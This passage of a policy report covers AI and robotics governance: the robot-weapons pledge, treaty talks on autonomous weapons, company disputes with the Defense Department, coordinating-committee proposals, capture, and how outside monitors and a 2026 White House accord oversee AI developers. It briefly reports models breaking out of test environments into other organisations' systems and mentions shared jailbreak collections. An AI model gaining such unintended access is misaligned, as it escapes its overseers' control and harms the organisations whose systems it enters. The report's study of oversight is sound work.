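In October 2022 six robot companies published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, which are mobile machines, such as four-legged "robot dogs", that customers can adapt for many jobs. Boston Dynamics led the group, which also included Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They also promised not to help others add weapons, to review customers' intended uses "when possible", and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

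There is no public evidence that any of the six has since armed a robot itself, but customers appear to have armed robots made by one of them, Unitree. In 2023 US Marines in California fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that reporters identified as a Unitree model. In 2024 an American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back, apparently also built on a Unitree machine. That May, Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle. Observers thought it looked like a Unitree product, and the company said it did not sell to the military.

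All of this is compatible with the pledge if Unitree did not know what its buyers intended. The signatories also had very different power to keep the pledge. Boston Dynamics' Spot cost about $75,000, and a company can interview the buyer of such an expensive machine and keep in touch through its software. A robot dog from Unitree cost a few thousand dollars and changed hands easily, and a company can't do much about a cheap machine that somebody resells.

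Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells robot dogs to the armed forces, did not sign the letter. A year earlier, a partner had displayed one of the company's robots with a rifle. An army that wanted an armed robot dog therefore had a willing supplier, and the pledge could at most affect which company it bought from. The pledge may still have protected the signatories' ordinary business by reassuring hospitals, factories and the public.

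Boston Dynamics seems to have recognised the limits of a promise. In 2023 it backed a Massachusetts bill that would ban armed robots and bind buyers as well as makers. The bill exempted the military and its contractors, the customers most likely to want armed robots.

### Autonomous weapons: principles among states

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

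In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to such weapons. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should review new weapons for legality and consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them. The principles rule out some bad arguments, such as a commander blaming the software, but they do not prohibit any weapon or specify how much control a human must have.

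Negotiators later worked on a standard of "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported in March 2026. Suppose one army has an operator approve every strike, and another has a commander approve a 20-kilometre zone in which drones may attack any vehicle overnight. Both could say their control suited the context. The standard would need much more detail before anyone could use it to judge either army.

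The United States preferred another soft instrument, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Endorsing states say they will test systems rigorously, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of this is in armies' own interest, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target may attack their own troops. The declaration could therefore spread good practice, but it does not call for states to give up weapons that work.

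Many governments wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. By August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross considered the negotiators' draft a sufficient basis for one. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November.

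Supporters of a treaty failed to get a mandate to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account openly sympathetic to them, describes how the text changed through the last night. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 the prohibitions had been removed and states had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

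An expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

The United States argued for voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. Both positions have some basis. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whatever the weapon, and a treaty without the main military powers would not cover most of the relevant arsenals. States could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. But governments that feel threatened can abandon binding treaties as well as voluntary norms, and several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

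Still, soft law prevailed here because a few states did not want binding rules and had a veto, not because it was faster. States took about five years of discussion under the convention to produce 11 general principles, and seven more to agree to draft a text of undecided status.

### Google's weapons pledge

States are also customers, and companies have tried to limit what they sell them. Google published its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract and promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

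The promise seems to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, a less flattering reason to withdraw, so its principles may have mattered less than the withdrawal suggests.

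On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. By that summer Google was one of four AI companies with Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each.

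Google broke no rule by rewriting its own pledge. Employees had made the pledge hard to ignore, but by 2025 they had less influence. Google had dismissed about 50 workers in 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with Israel. A pledge that staff win through protest is likely to last about as long as they keep their bargaining power.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held another of the four contracts. It had accepted military work in general, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that the company allow any lawful use.

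The department said it had no plans to use Claude in either way, but it objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do within the law. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but have no say over a chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. But "any lawful use" is only as restrictive as the law, and there is little law on autonomous weapons. The department can also rewrite its own directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

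Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, but thought current AI models were too unreliable to power them. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

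OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It said it had the same objection to autonomous weapons, but its published contract terms barred its AI from directing them only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends partly on the department's own policy.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

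Anthropic kept a costly promise when a powerful customer told the company to drop it, which is rare among voluntary commitments. It could afford to lose the contract because its annual revenue was running at about $14 billion. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting its position, and many consumers downloaded its app. A small company that sold only to the armed forces would have had none of this support.

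The dispute also reversed the usual pattern of enforcement, because the customer penalised a firm for keeping a promise and a competitor took the work. In the two-firm race, outsiders penalised a firm for breaking its promise. Regulators, insurers and courts can make a robotaxi company more careful because the state gains nothing when the company's cars drive through construction sites. When the state itself wants the capability, a company's main protection is a court willing to rule against the government. Even a victory there would protect only the company's right to refuse, and the department could still buy the weapon from another supplier.

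## Proposals for a coordinating body: its mandate, its members and the risk of capture

Companies, standards bodies and governments made the promises described so far mostly without reference to one another, and no one had the job of comparing them or noticing what they left out. Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach proposed an organisation to do this in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, a 2015 article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. They called it a governance coordinating committee and adapted the proposal for AI and robotics in 2018 and 2019. A coordinating body of this kind tracks and connects governance efforts and fills gaps between them, but is not a regulator.

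### The problem it was meant to solve

Marchant and Wallach's main example was nanotechnology in the United States during the 2000s. Several federal agencies, two university centres, a think-tank project, three standards bodies and various advocacy groups worked on governing it, often addressing the same questions. They produced more than a dozen significant soft law schemes. Marchant and Wallach saw this variety as partly a strength, but thought the efforts never combined into something large enough to matter. They did not estimate the harm caused by the lack of coordination, so it is hard to know how much a coordinator would have helped.

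AI soon had far more soft law programmes than nanotechnology; the Arizona State database lists 634. Marchant and Wallach compared the committee to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together. The comparison slightly overstates the committee's influence, because musicians have agreed to follow the conductor and play from the same score, whereas AI companies have not agreed to follow a committee or a common set of rules.

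### The care robot before the committee

Wallach and Marchant listed the committee's functions in their 2018 paper. The robot that reminds care-home residents to take their medicine is a fair test of those functions.

- **Tracking.** The committee would collect every significant programme and proposal for governing AI in one place. A robot maker could find BS 8611, the two IEEE standards and the rules on medical devices together, before finishing the design.
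- **Finding gaps and conflicts.** Staff would compare the programmes. They might notice that a transparency standard calls for detailed records of the robot's decisions while a privacy code tells the maker to store as little as possible about residents.
- **Early warning.** The committee would flag new problems that no programme covers. Nurses in several homes might report, for instance, that residents had begun hiding pills to stop the reminders.
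- **Scoring.** It could grade programmes on whether they measure anything and meet their own goals, much as Wang and colleagues later graded companies on the White House commitments.
- **Convening.** It would bring the interested parties together to negotiate a solution. Makers, nurses, residents and insurers might agree that a robot should normally tell a nurse after a second missed dose.
- **Recommending.** It would publish reports and road maps, and could suggest rules to an agency or legislature.
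- **Reporting to the public.** Families and journalists could ask it which dangers were real and which were speculative.

Finding gaps in oversight looks like the committee's most valuable work. Wallach and colleagues, in their Hastings Center report, point out that a company might develop a home robot for elderly people without testing it on any of them. Ethics boards review research on human subjects, so this robot could reach thousands of homes without any review. A medical device regulator might not notice it if the maker sold it as a household product. A committee with a few competent staff could notice it and tell both the regulator and the press.

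The committee would have less to add on most other questions about the robot. According to the same Hastings Center report, existing bioethical and legal standards will probably cover most uses of AI in health care, and coordination would be useful mainly where guidelines or court rulings conflict.

The committee could not settle whether a competent adult's refusal should outweigh her health and could only help people agree on a default. Wallach and Marchant likewise think there is no right answer when a driverless car must hit someone, but that a society can adopt a norm so that manufacturers know what is acceptable. The committee also could not take a robot out of service, decide who pays when a resident collapses, or make a manufacturer hand over its robots' records.

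A court would decide who pays, but the committee's work might influence the result. If the agreed default is two missed doses and the maker's robot waited for five, the resident's lawyer can use the difference against the maker. Wallach and Marchant note that following a recognised private standard gives a maker a partial defence. The committee's endorsement would strengthen both arguments. It would also give every maker a financial reason to want a lenient default, and so to care who sits on the committee.

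### Powers, money and staff

Marchant and Wallach gave the committee no regulatory power and warned that it should not usurp agencies' authority. Its influence would come from a reputation as an "honest broker". They wanted it to put soft law first and to propose legislation only when every other solution was impossible or insufficient.

They saw some room for bargaining within this mandate. The committee could warn an industry that if it did not regulate itself, the committee would propose laws that would probably be more bureaucratic and less adaptable. This familiar threat works only if the legislature listens to the committee. The mandate itself also weakens the threat, because a company that wants to delay legislation only has to keep suggesting untried voluntary measures.

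In 2018 Wallach and Marchant went further and proposed that governments create ways to punish anyone who caused harm by violating a soft standard. Violators would still face no penalty unless they caused harm, so the incentive to comply would be weak if harm is rare or hard to trace.

The 2015 article also suggests that a committee might help in "modulating the rate of development" of a technology. The committee could speed up a slow field by coordinating research funding or untangling patents, and it could press for problems to be solved before products went on sale. To slow development, it would rely on advice, influence and good relations with the people involved.

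Marchant and Wallach described four ways to fund their proposed committee: legislation, a private foundation, a mixture of public and private money, or industry fees. Their example of mixed funding was the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers. The closest precedent for their committee, the International Council on Nanotechnology, relied mainly on a $50,000 annual fee from its industry members. This made some advocacy groups reluctant to take part, and the council had closed by 2015. Marchant and Wallach recommended no single model, but they thought industry funding alone would probably be a poor one because of real or perceived conflicts of interest. If industry had to pay, a panel of neutral experts, rather than the companies, could oversee the spending, as the mobile-phone industry had arranged for some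 of its safety research.

They said much less about staff, whose number would depend on funding. A steering committee would represent the interested groups, and they hoped that a respected retired leader from industry, government, the military or academia would take on the project as a personal mission. In 2018 their open questions still included who would fund the committee, who would hire its staff and who would evaluate it. They thought the parties should negotiate the answers, which is reasonable, but a company that wanted to control the committee would start by trying to influence those answers.

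Marchant and Wallach recommended pilot committees for AI and for synthetic biology because opinions in those fields had not yet hardened as they had over genetically modified food. No country had set one up by 2018, according to the Hastings Center report by Wallach and colleagues. They considered this less important than the discussion the idea had started, a standard the proposal could hardly fail to meet.

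### The international versions

Wallach had begun planning an international version in 2016, with a global committee and partners for individual countries or regions. A large meeting, the International Congress for the Governance of AI, was to prepare for it. The congress's tasks included writing preliminary guidelines on when companies may use algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain, and when they should never use them.

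More than seventy people came to a planning meeting in New York in September 2018. The organisers first planned to hold the congress in late 2019, then settled on April 2020 in Prague. The City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* put expected attendance at up to 450 over three days in the National Museum. According to ICGAI, the congress's own organisation, the organisers called off the congress six weeks beforehand because of the pandemic and held online events in 2021 instead. The initiative ended that year. Its main product was a proposal for another body, a Global Governance Network for AI.

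Even if the pandemic had not disrupted it, the congress would have had no authority. Wallach said at the first online session that the organisers had called it a congress with "no illusion of legislative authority", according to Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021).

In 2020 Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to attach the idea to an institution that already had power. They proposed a permanent committee of the G20, the group of large economies, that would bring heads of government together with important non-state representatives. It would have four features:

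- formal links to the other bodies working on AI, inside and outside the G20;
- transparent procedures with rules that members could be held to;
- a foresight unit to watch for risks and gaps;
- a separate secretariat through which civil society and countries outside the G20 could take part in policy discussions.

This committee would have had more political weight than the 2015 version, but no more power to enforce anything. Jelinek and colleagues thought direct enforcement was neither feasible nor desirable. They expected trouble from great-power rivalry, from the G20's resistance to reforming itself, and from large businesses that had privileged informal access to it. They therefore proposed a lighter discussion forum as a first step, which would require no reform. There is no sign that the G20 set up the committee, although South Africa ran a temporary task force on AI during its presidency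 in 2025.

The most recent version came from the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, which had helped to convene the congress. In 2023 Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, described ten jobs that international bodies could do without a treaty:

1. encourage dialogue between countries;
2. study the risks and opportunities of AI;
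3. set shared expectations and harmonise standards;
4. supply technical tools, such as detectors for AI-made disinformation;
5. inform diplomats, legislators and the public;
6. help governments to write and carry out policy;
7. evaluate and monitor AI systems, including the computing power they use;
8. widen access to beneficial AI;
9. build public trust in oversight;
10. bring in groups that others have left out.

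Several of these match the 2015 committee's functions, but others would need far more money. Tracking codes of conduct needs only an office and a website, whereas certifying AI systems or building models for poor countries needs laboratories.

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen wanted to share the jobs among existing institutions and give the neglected ones to a new Global AI Observatory. It would keep a database of incidents, a register of the AI systems with the largest effects on society, and records of how systems had performed in countries that had tried them. A health ministry considering the care robot could look up what had happened elsewhere. This is an advantage over the 2015 design, which would have collected mainly rules and existing research. The weakness is that the observatory would depend on companies and governments to report their own failures. The Carnegie paper suggests that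 whistleblowing channels might help.

Nobody has created the observatory as proposed. The closest equivalent is probably the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, along with an annual dialogue among governments. The panel assesses research but cannot inspect companies. The Carnegie paper lists four earlier names for similar proposals, from the original committee to a "network of networks". Marchant and Wallach warned in 2015 that having several coordinators for one technology would defeat the purpose of having one. Existing institutions will be slow to join a new body if they fear losing authority to it.

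### Two bodies that exist

Two organisations already do parts of this work. The Partnership on AI dates from 2016, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The table compares them with the committee of 2015, using the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

| | Proposed committee | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
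|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Every interested group | About 140 partners, including companies, universities, charities and media | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| **Money** | Undecided | 53% from companies, 47% from philanthropy | Member fees; revenue of $3 million in 2025 |
| **Typical work** | Tracking rules, finding gaps, convening | Guidance, case studies, progress reports | Technical reports, research grants, sharing of threats |
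| **Discipline** | None | No procedure in its annual report | Conditions for joining, but no procedure for expulsion in its annual report |

The Partnership on AI comes closer to what Marchant and Wallach had in mind, because it has begun to check on companies as well as advise them. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a study in which two of the Partnership's staff reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 AI developers report the effects of their models after release. Among other things, they checked whether developers share data on how people use the models and whether they report incidents. According to its press release, the Partnership is also building a public hub, due to open in spring 2027, to track what governments and companies do after international summits. The hub would perform the tracking function that Marchant and Wallach proposed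 for their committee twelve years earlier.

It is less clear that the partnership changes what companies do. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen wrote that leading corporations primarily controlled it and that it had not gone much beyond voicing support for international governance. Companies are a clear minority of the partners but supply just over half of the money, and members can ignore the partnership's guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 and said it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, two of the best-known civil society groups to join early, are not on the latest list of partners. Anthropic and xAI are not on it either, so even strict rules from the partnership would not cover every frontier developer.

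The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower purpose and membership. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of taking safety seriously, and intends to contribute. Each member has one seat on the board. Most of the six representatives listed in the annual report run their companies' policy or public affairs work.

The Frontier Model Forum has done useful work that outsiders could not easily have done, and its members can share information that they would never bring to an open committee. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 they had exchanged details of security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The forum's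 lawyers had to design the exchange to comply with antitrust law. The forum also manages a research fund of about $12 million, which has paid for projects including a 322-question test of whether a model can help with practical problems in virology.

But the forum also serves its members' commercial interests. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reported that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to detect competitors who train cheap imitations on their models' answers. Imitations without safeguards may be dangerous, but they also cost the companies a lot of money.

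Outsiders have little formal say in the Frontier Model Forum. When the founders announced the forum, they promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the forum's *Our purpose*. A 2024 version of the forum's mission page still promised a global advisory board, but the forum's current page mentions only the director and the board of member representatives. The forum has, however, opened its new scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks to public comment until 21 December 2026, and will review the responses "in consultation with our members", according to *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

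The care-robot maker would get some help from the Partnership on AI's guidance on involving affected people and almost none from the forum. Neither body would notice that nobody had tested the robot with a resident.

### Who is supposed to sit on it

The proposals agree that a coordinating body needs several kinds of member, because each knows or controls something that the others do not.

Companies make many of the important decisions, such as what to sell and when. They also know how their products work and can contribute money to a coordinating body. Marchant and Wallach expected companies to join because they would learn early which products the public was likely to reject.

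**Engineers** can say whether a technical fix is possible. Wallach and Marchant wanted the committee to consider engineering solutions before any kind of rule, but they warned that engineers sometimes propose "fanciful gadgetry" that nobody can build with existing tools. For the care robot, an engineer could explain how reliably a camera can detect that somebody has swallowed a pill.

Governments can press companies to follow an agreement by buying only compliant products, punishing deception or threatening to legislate. They can also check whether companies keep their promises, as a federal task force now does for the accord that developers reached with the White House in September 2026.

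Civil society groups raise problems that companies would prefer to ignore. They can also take complaints to the press, which gives them some power even when they lose a vote.

**Affected people** know what the product is like in daily use. A resident can explain that it is humiliating when the robot repeats a reminder in front of visitors, and a nurse can explain that staff ignore its alerts at night because most are false.

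Deciding who chooses these people is harder. At the congress's first online session, Wallach complained of "patronizing inclusivity", in which the powerful decide who speaks for everybody else. His own proposals offer only partial answers. In the 2015 article, the choice of leaders depended on the funding. The G20 committee would have brought in outsiders through a secretariat, but governments would have held the top positions. Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023) suggests that member organisations should nominate the observatory's experts, as governments and scientific bodies do for the UN's climate panel. This takes the choice away from any single sponsor, but it favours people who already belong to an organisation.

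A care home resident with dementia belongs to no such organisation and cannot attend monthly meetings. The home, her daughter or a charity for the elderly might speak for her. But the daughter may want more monitoring than her mother would accept, the charity may take donations from robot makers, and the home may want to save on night staff. A committee could reduce the problem by interviewing residents in several homes and publishing what they said, instead of asking one person to represent them all.

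Equal numbers of seats do not guarantee balance, so the rules on who counts as independent matter as much as the number of seats. Suppose a committee gives three seats each to companies, engineers, governments, civil society and affected people, and decides by a majority of eight out of fifteen. If the engineers all work for the companies, the industry has six votes and needs only two more, which could come from officials who hope for jobs in the industry. If the committee requires consensus instead, the companies can block any decision with a single vote.

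### Capture and ethics washing

Critics of these bodies raise two objections, capture and ethics washing, that people tend to confuse. An oversight body is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees. Ethics washing means using committees, principles and reports to look responsible while changing nothing important. Unlike a captured body, which uses its influence for the wrong people, a body set up for ethics washing has no influence, and its existence is enough to help the company look responsible.

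Google's external council on AI is a standard example in arguments about ethics washing. Google announced the eight members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender people, immigration and climate change. Another member, a privacy researcher, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

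Google chose every member of the council, which had no power to stop a product. But the council never gave any advice, so nobody can know whether it would have been a sham. The dispute also exposed a difficulty with recommending balanced membership, because somebody has to decide what counts as balance. Google apparently wanted a range of political views, but many employees thought that range should not include an opponent of their colleagues' rights. The company decided what counted as balance, and then gave up on the council.

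Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools. Within days it paused the project, and nine of the twelve board members resigned.

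The board had worked as long as the company found its advice tolerable. When Axon's chief executive wanted something badly enough, he acted against the board's vote within a month. The members could then only resign publicly, and the threat of embarrassment may have contributed to the pause. But members can resign only once, and the company can then appoint more agreeable people. Axon later replaced the board with a new advisory council.

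Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the capture objection to the whole industry. Karpf, who studies technology and politics, was answering an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed rules for it. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely and thinks Amodei is sincere, but he objects to the incentives. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Karpf's view, each proposal would benefit the company, which could revise any that became inconvenient.

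Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary would eventually apply for one of those jobs, while an evaluator who earned as much would probably depend on the same investors and donors as the company. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

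The salary argument is strong, but it also applies to government supervisors, who earn less than the people they watch and some of whom move to banks. A legal mandate gives supervisors powers that someone present by invitation lacks, but it does not stop them from leaving for jobs in the industry. Karpf's claim that history shows exactly how industry self-regulation turns out is too simple, since the nuclear industry's own inspectorate seems to have made reactors safer. That success does fit his broader point, because a federal regulator backed the inspectorate.

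Free-market critics fear a different kind of capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing the approval process for generic drugs and making it so expensive that no generic ever reaches the market. It mainly worries that safety rules could be too strict for other developers, restricting open models, which anyone can download, and so protecting the companies that sell access to closed ones. Karpf worries instead that industry-designed oversight will be too weak. Both could be right about the same rule, because a test that Anthropic already runs costs it nothing extra but may be more than a company with twenty employees can manage.

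### How far a committee can protect itself

The usual reply is that nobody can govern AI without the companies, because they have so much of the expertise. A committee without industry members would have struggled to write a useful scale for jailbreaks, or even to learn which ones worked. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, responded to Amodei's earlier writing about AI risk by advising policymakers to consider his views while remembering how much he had at stake.

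This is a good reason to consult companies, but not to give them a vote. Carnegie Council wants companies to supply tools, technical information and suggestions about norms, but to have no final say in setting or enforcing them. The care-robot maker would explain to the committee why its camera misses some swallowed pills, then leave the room while the others decided how many misses were acceptable. Companies may disclose less on these terms. The Frontier Model Forum's members share information about their worst security flaws partly because only members receive it.

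Independent funding also helps guard against capture. The nanotechnology council lost the trust of some advocacy groups because industry paid for it, and the Partnership on AI's mixed funding is an improvement. In May 2026 the Partnership received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders (Partnership on AI, 2026). But much of the philanthropy in this field comes from people who made money in technology. Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors to the Frontier Model Forum's research fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Hastings Center workshops that developed the coordinating committee had a grant from a programme that Elon Musk financed with $10 million, and Musk now runs an AI developer. There is no evidence that either donor influenced the work. A public levy on AI companies, spent by a body they do not control, would be a more independent source of funding, but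 it would require legislation.

Public minutes make capture easier to see. If the committee publishes each vote, the members' outside income and any dissent, a journalist can notice that the same three members always side with the robot makers. Axon's board benefited from such openness because outsiders could compare its eight-to-four vote with what the company did next. But publicity also discourages candour. Nuclear inspectors wrote more frankly once their reports were confidential, and a company will not describe an unfixed security flaw in a public meeting.

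A committee could publish its decisions and reasons but keep the details of flaws private. The Frontier Model Forum has suggested a similar approach for tests of whether models help with biological weapons, with one tier of information for the public, one for trusted experts and one for the company alone. Its members worked out those tiers themselves. If a committee adopted the idea, people outside the companies would have to decide what belongs in the company-only tier, because companies would otherwise use it to withhold embarrassing information.

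None of these measures would have saved Google's council, because Google could abolish it. A charter could prevent that by fixing members' terms and requiring the sponsor to pay several years' budget in advance into an account it cannot withdraw from. The body could then continue to give advice, though the sponsor could still ignore it.

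## Monitoring: from self-reports to evaluators inside the company

A coordinating committee can compare only what someone has observed, and for most AI promises the observer works for the company that made them. In the two-firm race, a penalty of 2 deterred cheating only if outsiders caught more than half of all breaches. Monitoring arrangements are meant to raise that share. They differ in how much the monitor can see and how much the monitor depends on the company.

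A hypothetical breach helps to compare these forms of monitoring. A developer has promised to run 20 tests of a new model's hacking ability before letting its engineers use the model. The tests fall behind schedule, a manager cuts six of them, and the engineers get the model on the planned date.

| Monitor | What the monitor can detect | Who pays | Who may publish | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
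| Self-report | What staff record and choose to disclose | The company | The company | Whatever the company decides |
| Internal audit | Nearly anything in the company's records | The company | The company | A report to managers or directors |
| Hired external auditor | What the contract covers, usually over a few weeks | The company, as client | Depends on the contract | A critical report, or the auditor's resignation |
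| Embedded evaluator | Decisions as staff make them | Company, donors or government | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Public inspector | Whatever the law allows the inspector to demand | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | The authority, within secrecy rules | Orders, fines or a suspension |

The company's own report on the model would probably describe the 14 tests that ran, and it could be entirely accurate. A reader could spot the breach only by remembering that the company had promised 20. Self-reports do reveal real failures. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But outsiders can't tell how many incidents a company noticed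 and didn't report. Cruise omitted the worst part of a crash even from reports that federal rules required.

An internal auditor with access to the test logs could find the six missing tests in an afternoon. But she works for the same chief executive as the manager who cut them, and she can't publish what she finds. If her superiors decide that 14 tests were enough, she can accept their decision, resign or leak her findings.

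A hired external auditor can be blunter but usually sees less. An auditor hired to judge whether the company's tests were sound may approve 14 sound tests and never learn about the others. The company can also negotiate what becomes public. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 safety frameworks, and none included a promise to let outside evaluators publish without interference. The evaluator METR's assessment of Anthropic was published with redactions.

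An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access similar to an employee's. The main attraction is that the evaluator might be in the room when the manager proposes the cut, and could object on the Friday, before the engineers had the model. Everyone else in the table would normally learn of the breach afterward.

A public inspector probably wouldn't be there on the Friday, but she could demand the logs later and punish the company for refusing or lying. A government reviewer without such powers depends largely on the company's cooperation. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a 30-day review in which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation was voluntary and that the agencies got no authority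 to approve or block a launch.

There is therefore a tradeoff between access and independence. Internal auditors see the most but are also the most dependent on the company, while a hired auditor gives up some access for some independence. Embedded evaluation is an attempt to combine access and independence.

A finding also has to reach someone who can penalize the company for it. Suppose an internal team finds 80% of breaches but only one in ten of its findings becomes known outside the company. For deterrence, the chance of detection is then 8%. An external auditor who finds 40% of breaches and can publish everything exposes five times as many. If the two work independently, outsiders learn of about 45% of breaches, which is still too few to deter cheating at a penalty of 2. If the company lets its internal team report half of its findings to an outside authority, the combined figure rises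 to 64%, although neither the team nor the auditor has become better at finding breaches. The numbers are made up, but they suggest that rules about who hears a finding can matter as much as the skill of the people looking for breaches.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the most prominent American attempt so far to build several kinds of monitoring into one voluntary commitment. The company signatories were Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as *AISN #83* explains.

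The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length under its other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
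2. **An internal checking team.** Staff with the authority to do so make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** Someone from outside assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

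The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

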